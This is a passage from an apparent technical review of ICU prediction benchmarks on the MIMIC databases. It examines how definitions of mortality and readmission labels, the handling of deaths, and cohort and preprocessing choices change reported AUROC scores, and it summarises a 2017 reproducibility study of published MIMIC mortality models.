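Purushotham and colleagues used the same database but kept only each patient's first admission, to prevent information leaking between a patient's admissions. They also set the minimum age at 15 instead of 18, which probably matters much less. Their cohort has 35,627 admissions, of which 3,738 (10.49%) ended in death.

Keeping only first admissions tends to lower the death rate. A patient can die only in their last admission, so anyone admitted more than once counts as a survivor in this cohort, even if they died in the hospital on a later visit. Harutyunyan and colleagues keep later admissions, and their 48-hour minimum removes short, uncomplicated stays. Both choices tend to raise the death rate.

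The cohort also affects how well the same method appears to perform. SAPS-II uses the first 24 hours in both studies, but its AUROC is 0.804 for Purushotham and colleagues and 0.777 for Harutyunyan and colleagues. The two groups may have calculated the score slightly differently, but the most likely reason is that the 48-hour rule removes many of the easiest cases (people who were clearly dying on arrival or who needed only a night of observation). The gap of almost 0.03 is larger than the gap between logistic regression and the best LSTM in the 2019 table.

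Admission type and care unit help predict which patients will die, even without any measurements. In the Purushotham cohort, 2.2% of patients admitted for scheduled surgery died, compared with 12.0% of medical patients. The death rate was 3.4% in the cardiac surgery unit and 14.4% in the medical ICU. A model can therefore achieve a fairly good AUROC by recognising who came in for a planned operation. In a cohort of only medical patients, the same model would have to rank people who were all seriously ill, and its AUROC would probably fall.

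Both benchmarks have a set of 17 input variables, but the sets differ. Purushotham and colleagues took theirs from SAPS-II, so it includes age, urine output, several blood tests, the type of admission and three chronic conditions identified from diagnosis codes. They also tested a set of 135 raw variables. With 24 hours of data, their neural network's AUROC rose from 0.866 on the small set to 0.941 on the large one, while an ensemble of conventional models stayed at about 0.87. Doubling the window to 48 hours made little difference to the network on either set.

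### What changes when the deaths change

Purushotham and colleagues also kept the inputs the same and changed only the outcome. These are the results for SAPS-II, calculated from the first 24 hours:

| Death counted if it occurs | Share of admissions | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| within 2 days of ICU admission | 1.4% | 0.845 | 0.136 |
| within 3 days of ICU admission | 1.5% | 0.822 | 0.173 |
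| in hospital | 10.5% | 0.804 | 0.359 |
| within 30 days of discharge | 12.9% | 0.792 | 0.414 |
| within 1 year of discharge | 24.8% | 0.761 | 0.508 |

AUROC falls steadily as the horizon gets longer. Blood pressure on the first day predicts deaths on the second well, but a death ten months later may depend on a cancer that adds a few points to the SAPS-II score. AUPRC rises over the same range, largely because its chance level equals the share of patients who die, which grows with the horizon. A researcher could therefore get a higher AUROC by choosing a short horizon, or a higher AUPRC by choosing a long one.

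The two short-horizon rates should be read with some caution. In the later part of the database, the reported share of deaths within three days is slightly lower than the share within two, which is impossible if both describe the same patients.

The place of death matters as well as the time. Of the 3,738 patients in the Purushotham cohort who died in hospital, 2,860 died in the ICU and 878, nearly a quarter, died after leaving it. Training labels for ICU death count those 878 patients as survivors.

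Other studies repeat the prediction throughout the stay. In Harutyunyan and colleagues' second task, decompensation, the model predicts every hour from the fourth onwards whether the patient will die in the next 24 hours. The label is positive for 2.06% of about 3.4 million hours. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multi-task Learning and Multi-task Pre-training* (2020) describes similar rolling labels for death within 24 and 48 hours, tested at ten random moments per patient. Li and colleagues also count a marked worsening of the SOFA score, which measures organ failure, as decompensation. Their label is positive at about 20% of prediction points.

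In their tEHR study, Gupta and colleagues predict ICU death at ICU admission and in-hospital death at hospital admission. The model can use anything recorded before that point, including earlier admissions, but nothing from the stay it is predicting. For someone who has never been to the hospital before, that may be little more than age and sex. The AUROC of 0.932 for in-hospital death, higher than that of any model in the 2019 table, is therefore probably due in good part to a cohort in which most patients were at low risk of dying.

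| Study | Eligible patients | Record used | Prediction time | Death counted | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harutyunyan and colleagues | adults with one ICU stay in the admission, lasting at least 48 hours | first 48 hours in ICU | hour 48 | in hospital | 13.2% of 21,139 stays |
| Harutyunyan and colleagues, decompensation | adults with one ICU stay in the admission | ICU stay so far | every hour from hour 4 | within 24 hours | 2.1% of 3.4 million hours |
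| Purushotham and colleagues | over 15, first admission only | first 24 or 48 hours in ICU | hour 24 or 48 | in hospital | 10.5% of 35,627 admissions |
| Li and colleagues | first ICU stay of each admission, lasting at least 48 hours | first 48 hours in ICU | hour 48 | in hospital | 15.4% |
| Gupta and colleagues, ICU | patients entering an ICU | everything before ICU admission | ICU admission | in ICU | 7.8% of 93,606 stays |
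| Gupta and colleagues, hospital | patients entering the hospital | everything before hospital admission | hospital admission | in hospital | 2.9% of 349,230 admissions |

The death rate in the last column varies more than sixfold, from 2.1% to 15.4%, although every row concerns patients of the same hospital.

### Three difficult cases

Three hypothetical patients are each on a first admission. The first dies in the ICU 40 hours after arriving. The second leaves the ICU on day four, goes to a hospice on day six and dies there the next day. The third is on a ventilator with no prospect of recovery. On day four the family and doctors agree to stop treatment, and the patient dies in the ICU that evening.

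| Definition | Dies at hour 40 | Dies in hospice | Treatment withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harutyunyan and colleagues | excluded | survived | died |
| Purushotham and colleagues, in hospital, 24-hour window | died | survived | died |
| Purushotham and colleagues, within 30 days of discharge | died | died | died |
| Gupta and colleagues, ICU | died | survived | died |
| Gupta and colleagues, hospital | died | survived | died |

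Excluding the first patient from a forecast made at hour 48 is reasonable because the outcome is known by then. Including the patient would also reveal the outcome, since a record that stops at hour 40 looks different from one that continues. But this may be the patient for whom an early warning would have been most useful, and a model can achieve an excellent score on the 48-hour task without being tested on anyone similar. The hourly decompensation task does include this patient, and the correct answer is no from hour 4 to hour 15 and yes from hour 16 onwards.

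In the 48-hour task, a death at hour 49, one hour after the prediction, has the same label as a death on day 40. The later death is presumably much harder to foresee, and Harutyunyan and colleagues found that the channel-wise LSTM performed worse on longer stays.

A patient who is discharged to hospice and dies on a later day counts as a survivor under every definition that includes only deaths before discharge. Purushotham and colleagues take the in-hospital label from a field that contains a time of death only if the patient died during the admission. Harutyunyan and colleagues compare the date of death with the dates of admission and discharge, which gives the same label for this patient. The two labels might differ if the patient died on the evening of the discharge, because death records from outside the hospital often contain a date without an hour.

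The 30-day label appears to include deaths both in hospital and after discharge. If it does, the difference between 30-day mortality (12.9%) and in-hospital mortality (10.5%) amounts to roughly 850 people who left the hospital alive and were dead within a month, or more than one for every five deaths in hospital. Some of them must have died unexpectedly at home, but others will have gone to a hospice because their doctors expected them to die. The in-hospital label would count a high predicted risk for these hospice patients as an error, even though the prediction was medically sound.

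All the definitions agree about the third patient, but the label reflects both the illness, which made death likely, and a decision that determined when it happened. Another family might have asked the doctors to continue treatment for two more weeks, or arranged for the patient to die at home. The patient could then have died much later or been counted as a survivor, even with identical measurements over the first 48 hours.

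*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multi-task Learning and Multi-task Pre-training* partly solves this problem by treating changes to do-not-resuscitate and comfort-measures-only orders as outcomes separate from death. Under a comfort-measures-only order, staff relieve symptoms and no longer try to prolong life. With both labels, a researcher could check whether a mortality model is accurate among patients who had no such order at the time of prediction.

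### Illness, decisions and the place of death

The in-hospital label therefore depends on how ill patients are, what they and their doctors decide, and where they spend their last days. Where they spend their last days can change without any change in medicine. If a new hospice opened nearby and accepted patients at short notice, deaths in hospital would fall, and a model trained on older records would overestimate the risk of in-hospital death.

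Care decisions can also enter through the inputs. The 135 variables that improved the Purushotham network so much include morphine, sedatives, ventilator settings and whether the monitor's alarms were on. A nurse looking after a dying patient may well increase the morphine and turn off the alarms. It would be reasonable to predict death from these entries, and legitimate if they were recorded before the prediction time, but the staff would already know the patient was dying. Purushotham and colleagues did not test how much of the improvement came from such variables.

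The label is still worth using for several reasons. A death in hospital is a definite event that staff record at the time, so researchers do not have to rely on a coder's choice of diagnosis or, as with deaths after discharge, match names against an outside registry. Deaths are frequent enough in intensive care to train a model on a few tens of thousands of stays. Severity scores have predicted in-hospital death for decades, so researchers can compare a new model with methods that hospitals know well. Units also need to forecast these deaths when they check their own death rates.

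An alternative label is death within 30 days of admission, wherever it occurs. It would count the hospice patient correctly and remove most of the effect of where people die, but it would not separate the effects of illness from those of care decisions, and it depends on complete follow-up after discharge. The 30-day label used by Purushotham and colleagues starts at discharge, so a patient who spends two months in hospital and dies three weeks after leaving counts as a 30-day death, almost three months after admission.

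An imperfect label does less harm when comparing models than when treating patients. Every model is scored on the same hospice patients with the same wrong labels, so the errors lower all the scores and often leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking is less likely to hold if the models use different parts of the record. A nursing note from hour 40 may record that the family has asked for comfort care, while the 17 variables of the 2019 benchmark show only a falling blood pressure. A language model that uses the note could then score higher than an LSTM that uses the measurements, without being any better at estimating how ill the patient is.

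## Readmission: which returns count, and how deaths are handled

Readmission is harder to define than death in hospital, which happens once and appears in the hospital's records. A patient can return several times, for different reasons, and perhaps to a hospital whose records are not in MIMIC, so researchers have to decide which returns count. They also have to decide how to handle patients who died and so could not return, and that decision can change what a score means.

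### Four outcomes with one name

Papers use "readmission" for at least four outcomes. A patient may return to the ICU from an ordinary ward during the same admission, perhaps because the ICU moved them out too early. They may return to the ICU in a later admission. They may return to the hospital for any reason within 30 days of discharge, which is the usual outcome in comparisons of language models, including ClinicRealm. The fourth outcome includes only unplanned returns within 30 days, which hospitals most want to prevent, partly because a high readmission rate can lead to financial penalties.

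In their tEHR study, Gupta and colleagues tested ICU readmission and 30-day hospital readmission as separate tasks on MIMIC-IV. Which task was harder depended on the model. tEHR had a slightly higher AUROC on ICU readmission (0.794) than on hospital readmission (0.775), while XGBoost scored lower on ICU readmission (0.713) than on hospital readmission (0.742).

Suppose a patient enters the ICU on day 1, moves to a ward on day 4, returns to the ICU on day 6 and goes home on day 12. On day 26 he spends a night on a ward for planned chemotherapy. On day 33 another hospital admits him as an emergency with pneumonia. On day 80 he returns to the first hospital's ICU with sepsis.

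| Outcome after the first ICU stay or admission | Deciding event | What happened | Label in MIMIC-III | Label in MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back in the ICU, same admission | day 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| Back in the ICU, later admission | day 80 | yes | yes | yes |
| Back in hospital within 30 days, any reason | days 26 and 33 | yes | no | yes |
| Back in hospital within 30 days, unplanned | day 33 | yes | no | no |

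The label for any return within 30 days covers different returns in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV because MIMIC-III consists of intensive care admissions. It normally omits returns spent only on an ordinary ward, so a "hospital readmission" in MIMIC-III is in practice a return serious enough to involve the ICU again.

### Returns that are missing or hard to classify

Both labels for an unplanned return are wrong because the pneumonia admission was at another hospital. MIMIC has outside sources for deaths but none for admissions to other hospitals, so a patient readmitted elsewhere looks the same in the data as one who stayed well.

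If these missed returns were random, they would lower the AUROC only slightly. Let A be the AUROC with perfect labels and m the share of patients labelled "no return" who returned elsewhere. The model would rank a recorded return above a missed one only half the time, so the measured AUROC is (1 − m)A + m/2. If 80 of 1,000 discharged patients return, 20 of them to another hospital, then m is 20/940, or about 2%, and a true AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.794. The apparent readmission rate falls more, from 8% to 6%, and a model trained on these labels would underestimate every patient's risk by about a quarter.

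However, missed returns are unlikely to be random. A patient transferred to Boston from a distant hospital for an operation will probably go back to the distant hospital if something goes wrong. The admissions table records where patients came from, so a model can learn that such patients seldom return to the Boston hospital. It would then be predicting returns to that hospital only, which is useful for planning beds but could mislead a doctor deciding who needs a follow-up call.

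Planned returns cause the opposite error, since they add positive cases that nobody wanted to prevent. MIMIC-III records whether an admission was elective, and removing elective returns would exclude many planned ones. But the field describes how staff registered an admission, so a patient who comes back early for surgery that was already planned could be recorded as elective or non-elective. In *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling*, Datta, Cui and colleagues (2025) slightly overstate this limitation when they write that researchers using MIMIC-III cannot separate planned readmissions or transfers between hospitals from other returns. Their own model uses the admission type as an input.

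Transfers are harder to classify. If a patient goes to another hospital for a procedure and comes back two days later, the database records a discharge and a new admission, although the patient never went home. Excluding every return that began with a transfer would also exclude patients who fell ill at home, went to their local hospital first and were then sent to Boston.

### ClinicalBERT's version of the task

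Many later language-model papers adopted the task as defined in *ClinicalBert* (Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath, 2019), which predicts 30-day readmission from MIMIC-III notes alone. An admission was positive if the patient returned within 30 days, but returns for an appointment counted as negative because the aim was to predict unexpected ones. Huang et al. excluded admissions that ended in death, and newborns, whose notes and patterns of return are different. This left 34,560 patients, with 2,963 positive and 42,358 negative admissions, a positive rate of 6.5%.

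ClinicalBERT has the same 512-token limit as BERT, so Huang and colleagues cut each patient's notes into n chunks, had the model score each one, and combined the scores:

risk = (P_max + P_mean × n/c) / (1 + n/c)

Here P_max is the highest chunk score, P_mean is the average, and c is a constant set to 2 using validation data. The formula includes the maximum because the sentence that matters may appear in only one chunk. But when there are many chunks, one is likely to get a high score by chance, so the weight on the average grows with the number of chunks, n. Dividing by 1 + n/c keeps the result between 0 and 1.

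For example, four chunks with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8 have a maximum of 0.8 and a mean of 0.4. Since n/c is 2, the risk is (0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.53. With 20 chunks and the same maximum and mean, n/c would be 10 and the risk would fall to 0.44.

Huang and colleagues ran the test in two settings. In one, the model read the discharge summary. They point out that doctors may write this summary after the patient has left, too late to affect the stay. In the other, the model read only notes from the first two or three days, and they excluded patients who had left by then. They could not tell what hour each note was written, so the two-day cutoff fell between 24 and 48 hours after admission and the three-day cutoff between 48 and 72, depending on when the patient arrived.

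| Model | Discharge summary: AUPRC | Discharge summary: recall at 80% precision | Notes to 24–48 h: AUROC | Notes to 48–72 h: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.674 ± 0.027 | 0.217 ± 0.119 | 0.648 ± 0.029 | 0.654 ± 0.035 |
| LSTM on word vectors | 0.686 ± 0.029 | 0.223 ± 0.103 | 0.649 ± 0.044 | 0.656 ± 0.035 |
| BERT | 0.678 ± 0.016 | 0.172 ± 0.101 | 0.659 ± 0.034 | 0.661 ± 0.028 |
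| ClinicalBERT | 0.701 ± 0.021 | 0.242 ± 0.111 | 0.674 ± 0.038 | 0.672 ± 0.039 |

On discharge summaries, ClinicalBERT's AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.694 for the LSTM and 0.692 for BERT. ClinicalBERT scored highest on every metric, but its lead was mostly smaller than the standard deviation over five runs, and a bag-of-words model did nearly as well. Its AUROC was about 0.04 lower on early notes, but that may be acceptable because they allow a prediction while the patient is still in the hospital.

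The AUPRC values are far too high for a test set with 6.5% positive cases, where chance is 0.065. A test set with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative cases would explain them, though the paper does not describe balancing the classes. The RePrompT study supports this reading. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues had 53.7% positive cases on MIMIC-III and reported similar values, an AUROC of 0.688 and an AUPRC of 0.719.

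If the test set was balanced, the reported 80% precision would not hold in the full cohort. On a balanced set, 80% precision means the model flags four patients who return for every one who does not. The full cohort has about 14 negative admissions for each positive one, so the same threshold would produce about 14 false alarms for every four correct ones, a precision of about 22%. Huang and colleagues chose this measure because staff ignore alarms when too many are false.

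Encoders have improved since these results were published, and Huang and colleagues advised hospitals to retrain the model on their own notes rather than use the MIMIC weights. The results are now of historical interest, but the decision to exclude deaths still matters.

### Three ways to treat a death

Death is a *competing event* for readmission, which in statistics means an event that prevents the outcome of interest from happening. Let R be the share of all patients who return within the window and D the share who die first. If researchers count deaths as negative, the positive rate is R. If they exclude deaths, it is R/(1 − D), the rate among patients who did not die first. If they count deaths as positive, creating a composite readmission label, it is R + D.

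*Cross-Modal Alignment via Variational Copula Modelling* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counts deaths in hospital as positive cases for readmission. Its method combines measurements with notes or X-rays, and its MIMIC-III data have 21,139 ICU stays, the same number as the 48-hour mortality benchmark of 2019. The paper lists 3,987 positive cases for readmission and 2,795 deaths in hospital, so the other 1,192 positive cases must be patients who left alive and returned.

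The last column below is for a hypothetical model that predicts death perfectly but has no information about readmission. It ranks every patient who will die above every patient who will survive, and orders the survivors at random.

| Deaths are | Positive cases | All cases | Positive rate | AUROC of the perfect death forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excluded | 1,192 | 18,344 | 6.5% | 0.50 |
| negative | 1,192 | 21,139 | 5.6% | 0.43 |
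| positive | 3,987 | 21,139 | 18.9% | 0.85 |

With deaths excluded, the positive rate matches the 6.5% reported by Huang and colleagues, although the two cohorts differ. The hypothetical model's AUROC ranges from worse than chance to very good, even though its predictions stay the same.

Counting deaths as negative puts the sickest patients in the same class as those who recovered fully, so a model can improve its score by giving dying patients a low readmission risk. A model that identified every death and ranked those patients lowest, without distinguishing among the rest, would have an AUROC of 0.57.

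Excluding patients who die during the stay avoids this. It is clearly right for predictions made at discharge, when everyone knows who survived. But when a forecast is made at hour 48, nobody knows yet who will survive, so the hospital would also use the model on patients who later die, a group the researchers left out of the test.

Researchers must also decide how to label patients who die after discharge. Some of the roughly 850 patients in the Purushotham cohort who died within a month of leaving will have died without returning. Datta and colleagues label every patient who does not return within 30 days as 0, so a patient who dies at home in the first week gets the same label as one who recovers. Their paper does not state whether they excluded patients who died in hospital.

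### When most of the "readmissions" are deaths

The composite label also appears in a second 2025 paper, *Amplifying Prominent Representations in Multimodal Learning via Variational Dirichlet Process* (Chan, Wu and colleagues), which has the same counts. The two papers share four authors, so they are not independent examples. Both introduce the readmission task as predicting whether a patient will return within 30 days of discharge, and mention only in an appendix that patients who died in hospital also count as positive cases.

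The positive readmission cases include patients who died in the hospital. These deaths account for 2,795 of 3,987 positive cases (70%) on MIMIC-III and 3,153 of 4,603 (68.5%) on MIMIC-IV.

How much of the reported score could come from predicting death alone? AUROC compares positive with negative cases, and the positive cases here are of two kinds, so it splits into two parts:

AUROC = w × A_death + (1 − w) × A_return

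Here w is the share of positive cases that are deaths. A_death is the probability that a patient who dies gets a higher score than one who neither dies nor returns, and A_return is the same probability for a patient who returns. A model with no information about returns has an A_return of 0.5. The AUROC that Wu and colleagues report for their mortality task is a reasonable estimate of A_death. On MIMIC-III this gives 0.70 × 0.856 + 0.30 × 0.5, or about 0.75.

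| Data | Deaths among positive cases | Mortality AUROC | Expected from predicting death alone | Reported readmission AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, all stays | 70.1% | 0.856 | 0.750 | 0.754 |
| MIMIC-III, stays with notes | 73.7% | 0.854 | 0.761 | 0.754 |
| MIMIC-IV, all stays | 68.5% | 0.858 | 0.745 | 0.771 |
| MIMIC-IV, stays with X-rays | 70.5% | 0.827 | 0.731 | 0.737 |

In three of the four rows, the reported score is within 0.01 of what a model would get by predicting death and guessing about returns. This estimate is rough because the share of deaths in the test set may differ by a few points from the share in the whole dataset, which would change the expected score by about 0.01. In the fourth row, which covers all MIMIC-IV stays, the reported score is clearly higher than the estimate. If the model ranked deaths as well there as in the mortality task, its A_return would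 be about 0.58.

The models may still have learned something about returns. A network trained on the composite label might rank deaths slightly worse than a mortality model does, but rank returns much better. Reporting A_death and A_return separately would show whether this is the case, and requires no new training.

The label also makes it hard to tell how much text helps prediction. On the MIMIC-IV stays with X-rays, Chan and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.703 from measurements alone and 0.538 from radiology reports alone. They chose radiology reports partly because these do not mention death, so a model can't read the outcome directly from them. But about 70% of the positive cases are deaths, so the 0.538 is little evidence of whether a report can help predict who will come back.

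There is still a good argument for a composite label of "death or readmission". Wu and colleagues predict from the first 48 hours in the ICU, when both outcomes are still possible. The composite label is defined for every patient and never counts a death as a success. Clinical trials often combine death and hospitalisation for the same reason, since a treatment that increased deaths could otherwise appear to prevent readmissions. The composite is the right outcome to predict for a hospital that wants to know which patients will go home and stay there.

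The composite outcome needs to go by that name, though, because death and readmission call for different responses. An early clinic appointment cannot help a patient who dies in the ICU. The composite also overlaps heavily with the mortality task that both papers report alongside it. A method that predicts death better will therefore improve on both tasks, and readers may mistake this for two separate successes.

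### Positive rates and scores across studies

| Study | Database | Cases | Positive if | Positive rate | Readmission AUROC | Mortality AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | MIMIC-III | 12,456 admissions | return within 30 days | 4.0% | 0.845 | 0.920 |
| Huang and colleagues | MIMIC-III | 45,321 admissions, deaths excluded | unplanned return within 30 days | 6.5% | 0.714 | – |
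| Wu and colleagues | MIMIC-III | 21,139 ICU stays | return within 30 days or death in hospital | 18.9% | 0.754 | 0.856 |
| Wu and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | 25,071 ICU stays | return within 30 days or death in hospital | 18.4% | 0.771 | 0.858 |
| Gupta and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | hospital admissions | return within 30 days | about 21% | 0.775 | 0.932 |
| Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues | MIMIC-III | patients with several admissions | readmission, predicted for the next visit | 53.7% | 0.688 | 0.646 |
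| Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | patients with several admissions | readmission, predicted for the next visit | 53.5% | 0.706 | 0.673 |

Wu and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues have similar positive rates on MIMIC-IV for different reasons. Wu and colleagues' rate includes deaths, and only 6.6% of their surviving patients returned. Gupta and colleagues' return rate is higher, probably because they include ordinary ward admissions, both as starting points and as returns. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues dropped every patient with a single visit, so everyone in their cohort came back at some point. A hospital could not select patients this way, because it does not know at discharge who will have another visit.

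The positive rate can even vary within one table of results. Precision, sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity (the share of negative cases that a model leaves unflagged) together determine the share of positive cases in a test set:

positives / negatives = precision / (1 − precision) × (1 − specificity) / sensitivity

This gives a positive rate of about 4% for Datta and colleagues' best readmission model, as their description of the data suggests. The rate is about 12% for their logistic regression and about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they prompted without training, so the rows seem to come from different test sets. Datta and colleagues note, as an exception to their model's lead, that a prompted medical model, Llama3-Med42-8B, had a higher AUPRC (0.21 compared with 0.15). But an AUPRC of 0.21 is about chance level when 20% of cases are positive, and 0.15 is nearly four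 times chance level when 4% are.

Most studies that report both tasks find readmission harder to predict than death. One reason is that patients who die in hospital usually deteriorate while staff are measuring their blood pressure and lactate every few hours, whereas a patient who returns on day 20 got worse after going home, where nobody was recording it. Doctors also keep patients with worrying results in hospital, so those who leave resemble each other more than those who enter the ICU. Some of the remaining difference in their risk of readmission depends on whether they can afford their drugs or have someone to look after them, details that are often missing from MIMIC-IV's notes.

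Datta and colleagues' readmission score of 0.845 is the highest in the table, but it needs some caution, partly because their test set has only about 92 positive cases. They attribute much of the result to explanations written by a fine-tuned language model and converted into inputs for a conventional classifier. Without the explanations, the AUROC fell to 0.70 for readmission but only to about 0.88 for mortality. This would fit the idea that notes matter more for predicting readmission, while measurements are enough to predict most deaths. However, the language model's own readmission forecasts ranked patients no better than chance (AUROC 0.506), so it is unclear how its explanations could help the classifier so much.

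RePrompT is the exception, with higher scores for readmission than for mortality on both databases. This is because it defines mortality as death during the patient's next visit and predicts it from earlier visits, so the model has no measurements from the stay in which the death occurs. That makes predicting death much like predicting readmission, since both involve events after the patient has gone home.

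## Cohort selection and preprocessing

Two teams that use the same label, prediction time and observation window can still train their models on different data. Each team must decide which database rows count as a heart rate, how to handle impossible values, and which patients have too few measurements to keep. Papers often describe these decisions in only a sentence or two, or leave them out.

### One heart rate on its way to the model

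MIMIC-III stores each bedside measurement under an item code, and the codes depend on the software in use at the time. Heart rate, an example given in *MIMIC-Extract* (Wang, McDermott and colleagues, 2019), has code 211 in CareVue and 220045 in MetaVision, which replaced CareVue in 2008. A team that looks up only the MetaVision code will find no heart rates for the earlier patients. If it then drops everyone without a heart rate, it loses most patients from before 2008, perhaps without noticing. Wang and colleagues grouped the codes by hand, which reduced 269 raw variables to 104.

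Some temperatures are in Fahrenheit and others in Celsius, so they need to be converted to a single unit. Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, accept temperatures from 21 to 50°C and delete the rest as errors. Applying that range before conversion would delete nearly every Fahrenheit reading, including a normal 98.6°F (37°C).

Teams also disagree about which values to treat as errors. Subedar and colleagues keep heart rates up to 600 beats per minute, because a heart in ventricular fibrillation can reach 500 and such patients matter a great deal to a mortality model. Wang and colleagues use inner and outer limits. They treat values outside the outer limits as missing and replace values between the two limits with the nearest valid value. This removed 5,402 measurements and changed 35,251, together less than 0.06% of the total. They took the limits from the code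 of the 48-hour benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues, whose own public pipeline had outlier detection switched off.

So few values may seem unimportant, but one of them can dominate a patient's record. Suppose a nurse types 1,100 instead of 110:

| Hour | Recorded | Error kept, last value carried forward | Error removed, last value carried forward | Error removed, nearby values averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
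| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | – | 90 | 90 | 102 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 90 | 110 |
| 4 | – | 1,100 | 90 | 116 |
| 5 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 | 126 | 126 | 126 | 126 |
| Mean | 359 | 438 | 101 | 111 |

The last column uses a method from Subedar and colleagues, which averages the three nearest readings, weighting each by one over its distance in hours. For hour 2 this gives (90/1 + 120/3 + 126/4) / (1 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 102. The result looks more natural than the flat line in the previous column, but it uses later readings. That is harmless if the model makes its forecast at hour 6, but a forecast at hour 3 would wrongly rely on readings that had not yet been taken.

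When a patient has no earlier reading to carry forward, Harutyunyan and colleagues insert a normal value. Wang and colleagues use the patient's average, or the training set's average if the patient's measurement was never taken. They also tell the model which values were measured and how old each one is. Subedar and colleagues replace any values still missing with zero.

The width of the time bins matters too. Wang and colleagues average measurements over each hour and acknowledge that this discards detail. *SurvBench* (2025), a pipeline for predicting the time until an event, averages over four hours by default, so a severe twenty-minute drop in blood pressure may barely show.

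Finally, the team must decide how to handle sparse records. Subedar and colleagues test three rules for excluding patients, using 24 hours of data on seven vital signs. The first excludes anyone with a ten-hour gap in any single vital sign, the second anyone with two consecutive hours without any measurement, and the third anyone missing at least 10% of the 168 hourly values. They suggest that patients with no measurements for a time could have been in the operating theatre. If so, a rule meant to ensure data quality, the second, would exclude surgical patients. In the Purushotham cohort, patients admitted for scheduled surgery died far less often than medical patients.

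Requiring notes has a similar effect. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) follows the 48-hour benchmark and uses the same task name, but keeps only patients with at least one usable note from those two days. This leaves 15,861 of the 21,139 stays, and about 11% of the test patients died, compared with 13.2% in the full benchmark.

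### Rebuilding 28 published studies

In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) tested whether a reader could reconstruct a cohort from a paper's description. They found 328 studies that used MIMIC, 27 of which presented a mortality model, and added nine more from the reference lists. They dropped six that used bedside waveforms or did not report an AUROC, and two whose criteria were too complex to reproduce. The remaining 28 studies contained 38 experiments.

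"Reproducibility in critical care: a mortality prediction case study" tried to reproduce published mortality prediction studies that used MIMIC data. For every experiment, it first removed patients under 15, stays without a heart rate or with incomplete admission records, stays shorter than four hours, and the accounts that hospitals open for organ donors, which can look like readmissions. It then applied the original study's own criteria, sometimes guessing at a rule that the publication implied but didn't state, usually a minimum length of stay. It did not contact the original researchers, because the aim was to find out what could be reproduced from the publications alone.

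In half of the experiments, the sample that Johnson, Pollard and Mark rebuilt was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one, and it was usually larger. The biggest gap was 11,767 patients, for a 2015 study by Ghassemi and colleagues. That study reported 10,202 adults with more than six notes and more than 100 words of text, but Johnson, Pollard and Mark found 21,969 using the same criteria.

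Death rates also differed between the published and rebuilt cohorts. In an earlier study by Ghassemi's group, 3.2% of patients died within 30 days of leaving hospital, compared with 16.9% in the rebuilt cohort. Johnson, Pollard and Mark think that several such studies excluded patients who died in hospital but didn't report it, perhaps because the rule seemed obvious. A 2009 study by Hug and Szolovits was one of the closest matches in size, with 10,066 patients reported and 10,696 rebuilt. Johnson, Pollard and Mark credit this to the full description in Hug's doctoral thesis. But the published death rate was 17.0% and the rebuilt rate was 6.35%, so cohorts of similar size may still contain different patients or use different labels.

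Some ambiguities in cohort descriptions are easy to miss. "Medical ICU patients" could mean patients staying in that unit or patients under the care of its doctors, and the two groups differ when the unit is full and some of its patients are placed elsewhere. "Excluded patients with missing data" doesn't specify which data were required. A criterion such as "included patients with at least one heart rate" does, and can be turned directly into code. Code was public for only three of the 28 papers.

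Johnson, Pollard and Mark then trained two simple models on each rebuilt cohort, logistic regression and boosted trees, without tuning either one. The inputs were mostly the first, last, lowest and highest vital signs in the window and the first and last laboratory results. Logistic regression equalled or beat the best published score in 64% of the comparisons, and boosted trees did so in 82%. These are some of the results for death in hospital:

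| Published study | Patients or stays reported | Rebuilt | Published AUROC | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caballero Barajas and Akella, 72 hours | 11,648 | 11,648 | 0.739 | 0.914 | 0.931 |
| Ghassemi and colleagues, 2015 | 10,202 | 21,969 | 0.812 | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| Harutyunyan and colleagues, early version | 42,276 | 45,493 | 0.863 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| Pirracchio and colleagues | 24,508 | 28,795 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
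| Celi and colleagues, brain haemorrhage | 223 | 350 | 0.958 | 0.829 | 0.893 |
| Ding and colleagues, 2012 challenge data | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.818 | 0.827 | 0.846 |
| Johnson and colleagues, 2012 challenge data | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.860 | 0.827 | 0.846 |

The comparison can't show that most of the published models were worse than logistic regression, because a rebuilt cohort can differ from the original. The rebuilt cohort in the Harutyunyan row has more than twice as many stays as the benchmark's mortality task (21,139). It apparently lacks the 48-hour minimum stay, and so keeps the easy cases that this rule removes. Logistic regression reached 0.929 on the rebuilt cohort, compared with 0.848 on the benchmark's own.

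The rows for the 2012 PhysioNet challenge are more informative because the challenge distributed a fixed set of patients. The match still isn't perfect, with a death rate of 13.85% in two of the original papers and 14.35% in the rebuilt data. But the large gaps in the other rows largely disappear. Untuned boosted trees scored 0.846, higher than all but one of the four published models, which ranged from 0.818 to 0.860.

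Caution is also needed because many of the original researchers were trying to summarise a patient's condition or find groups of similar patients, and predicted death only as a check. Some used MIMIC-II, which takes ICU admission times from a different source. The times usually differ by no more than a few hours, but that is enough to change whether a patient meets a minimum-stay requirement.

The study establishes that in 2017 a published AUROC for "mortality on MIMIC" was poor evidence that a new model had improved on an old one, because the choice of patients and inputs could change the score by more than most papers claimed to have gained. The same problem arises today when a language model is compared with a baseline score taken from another paper.

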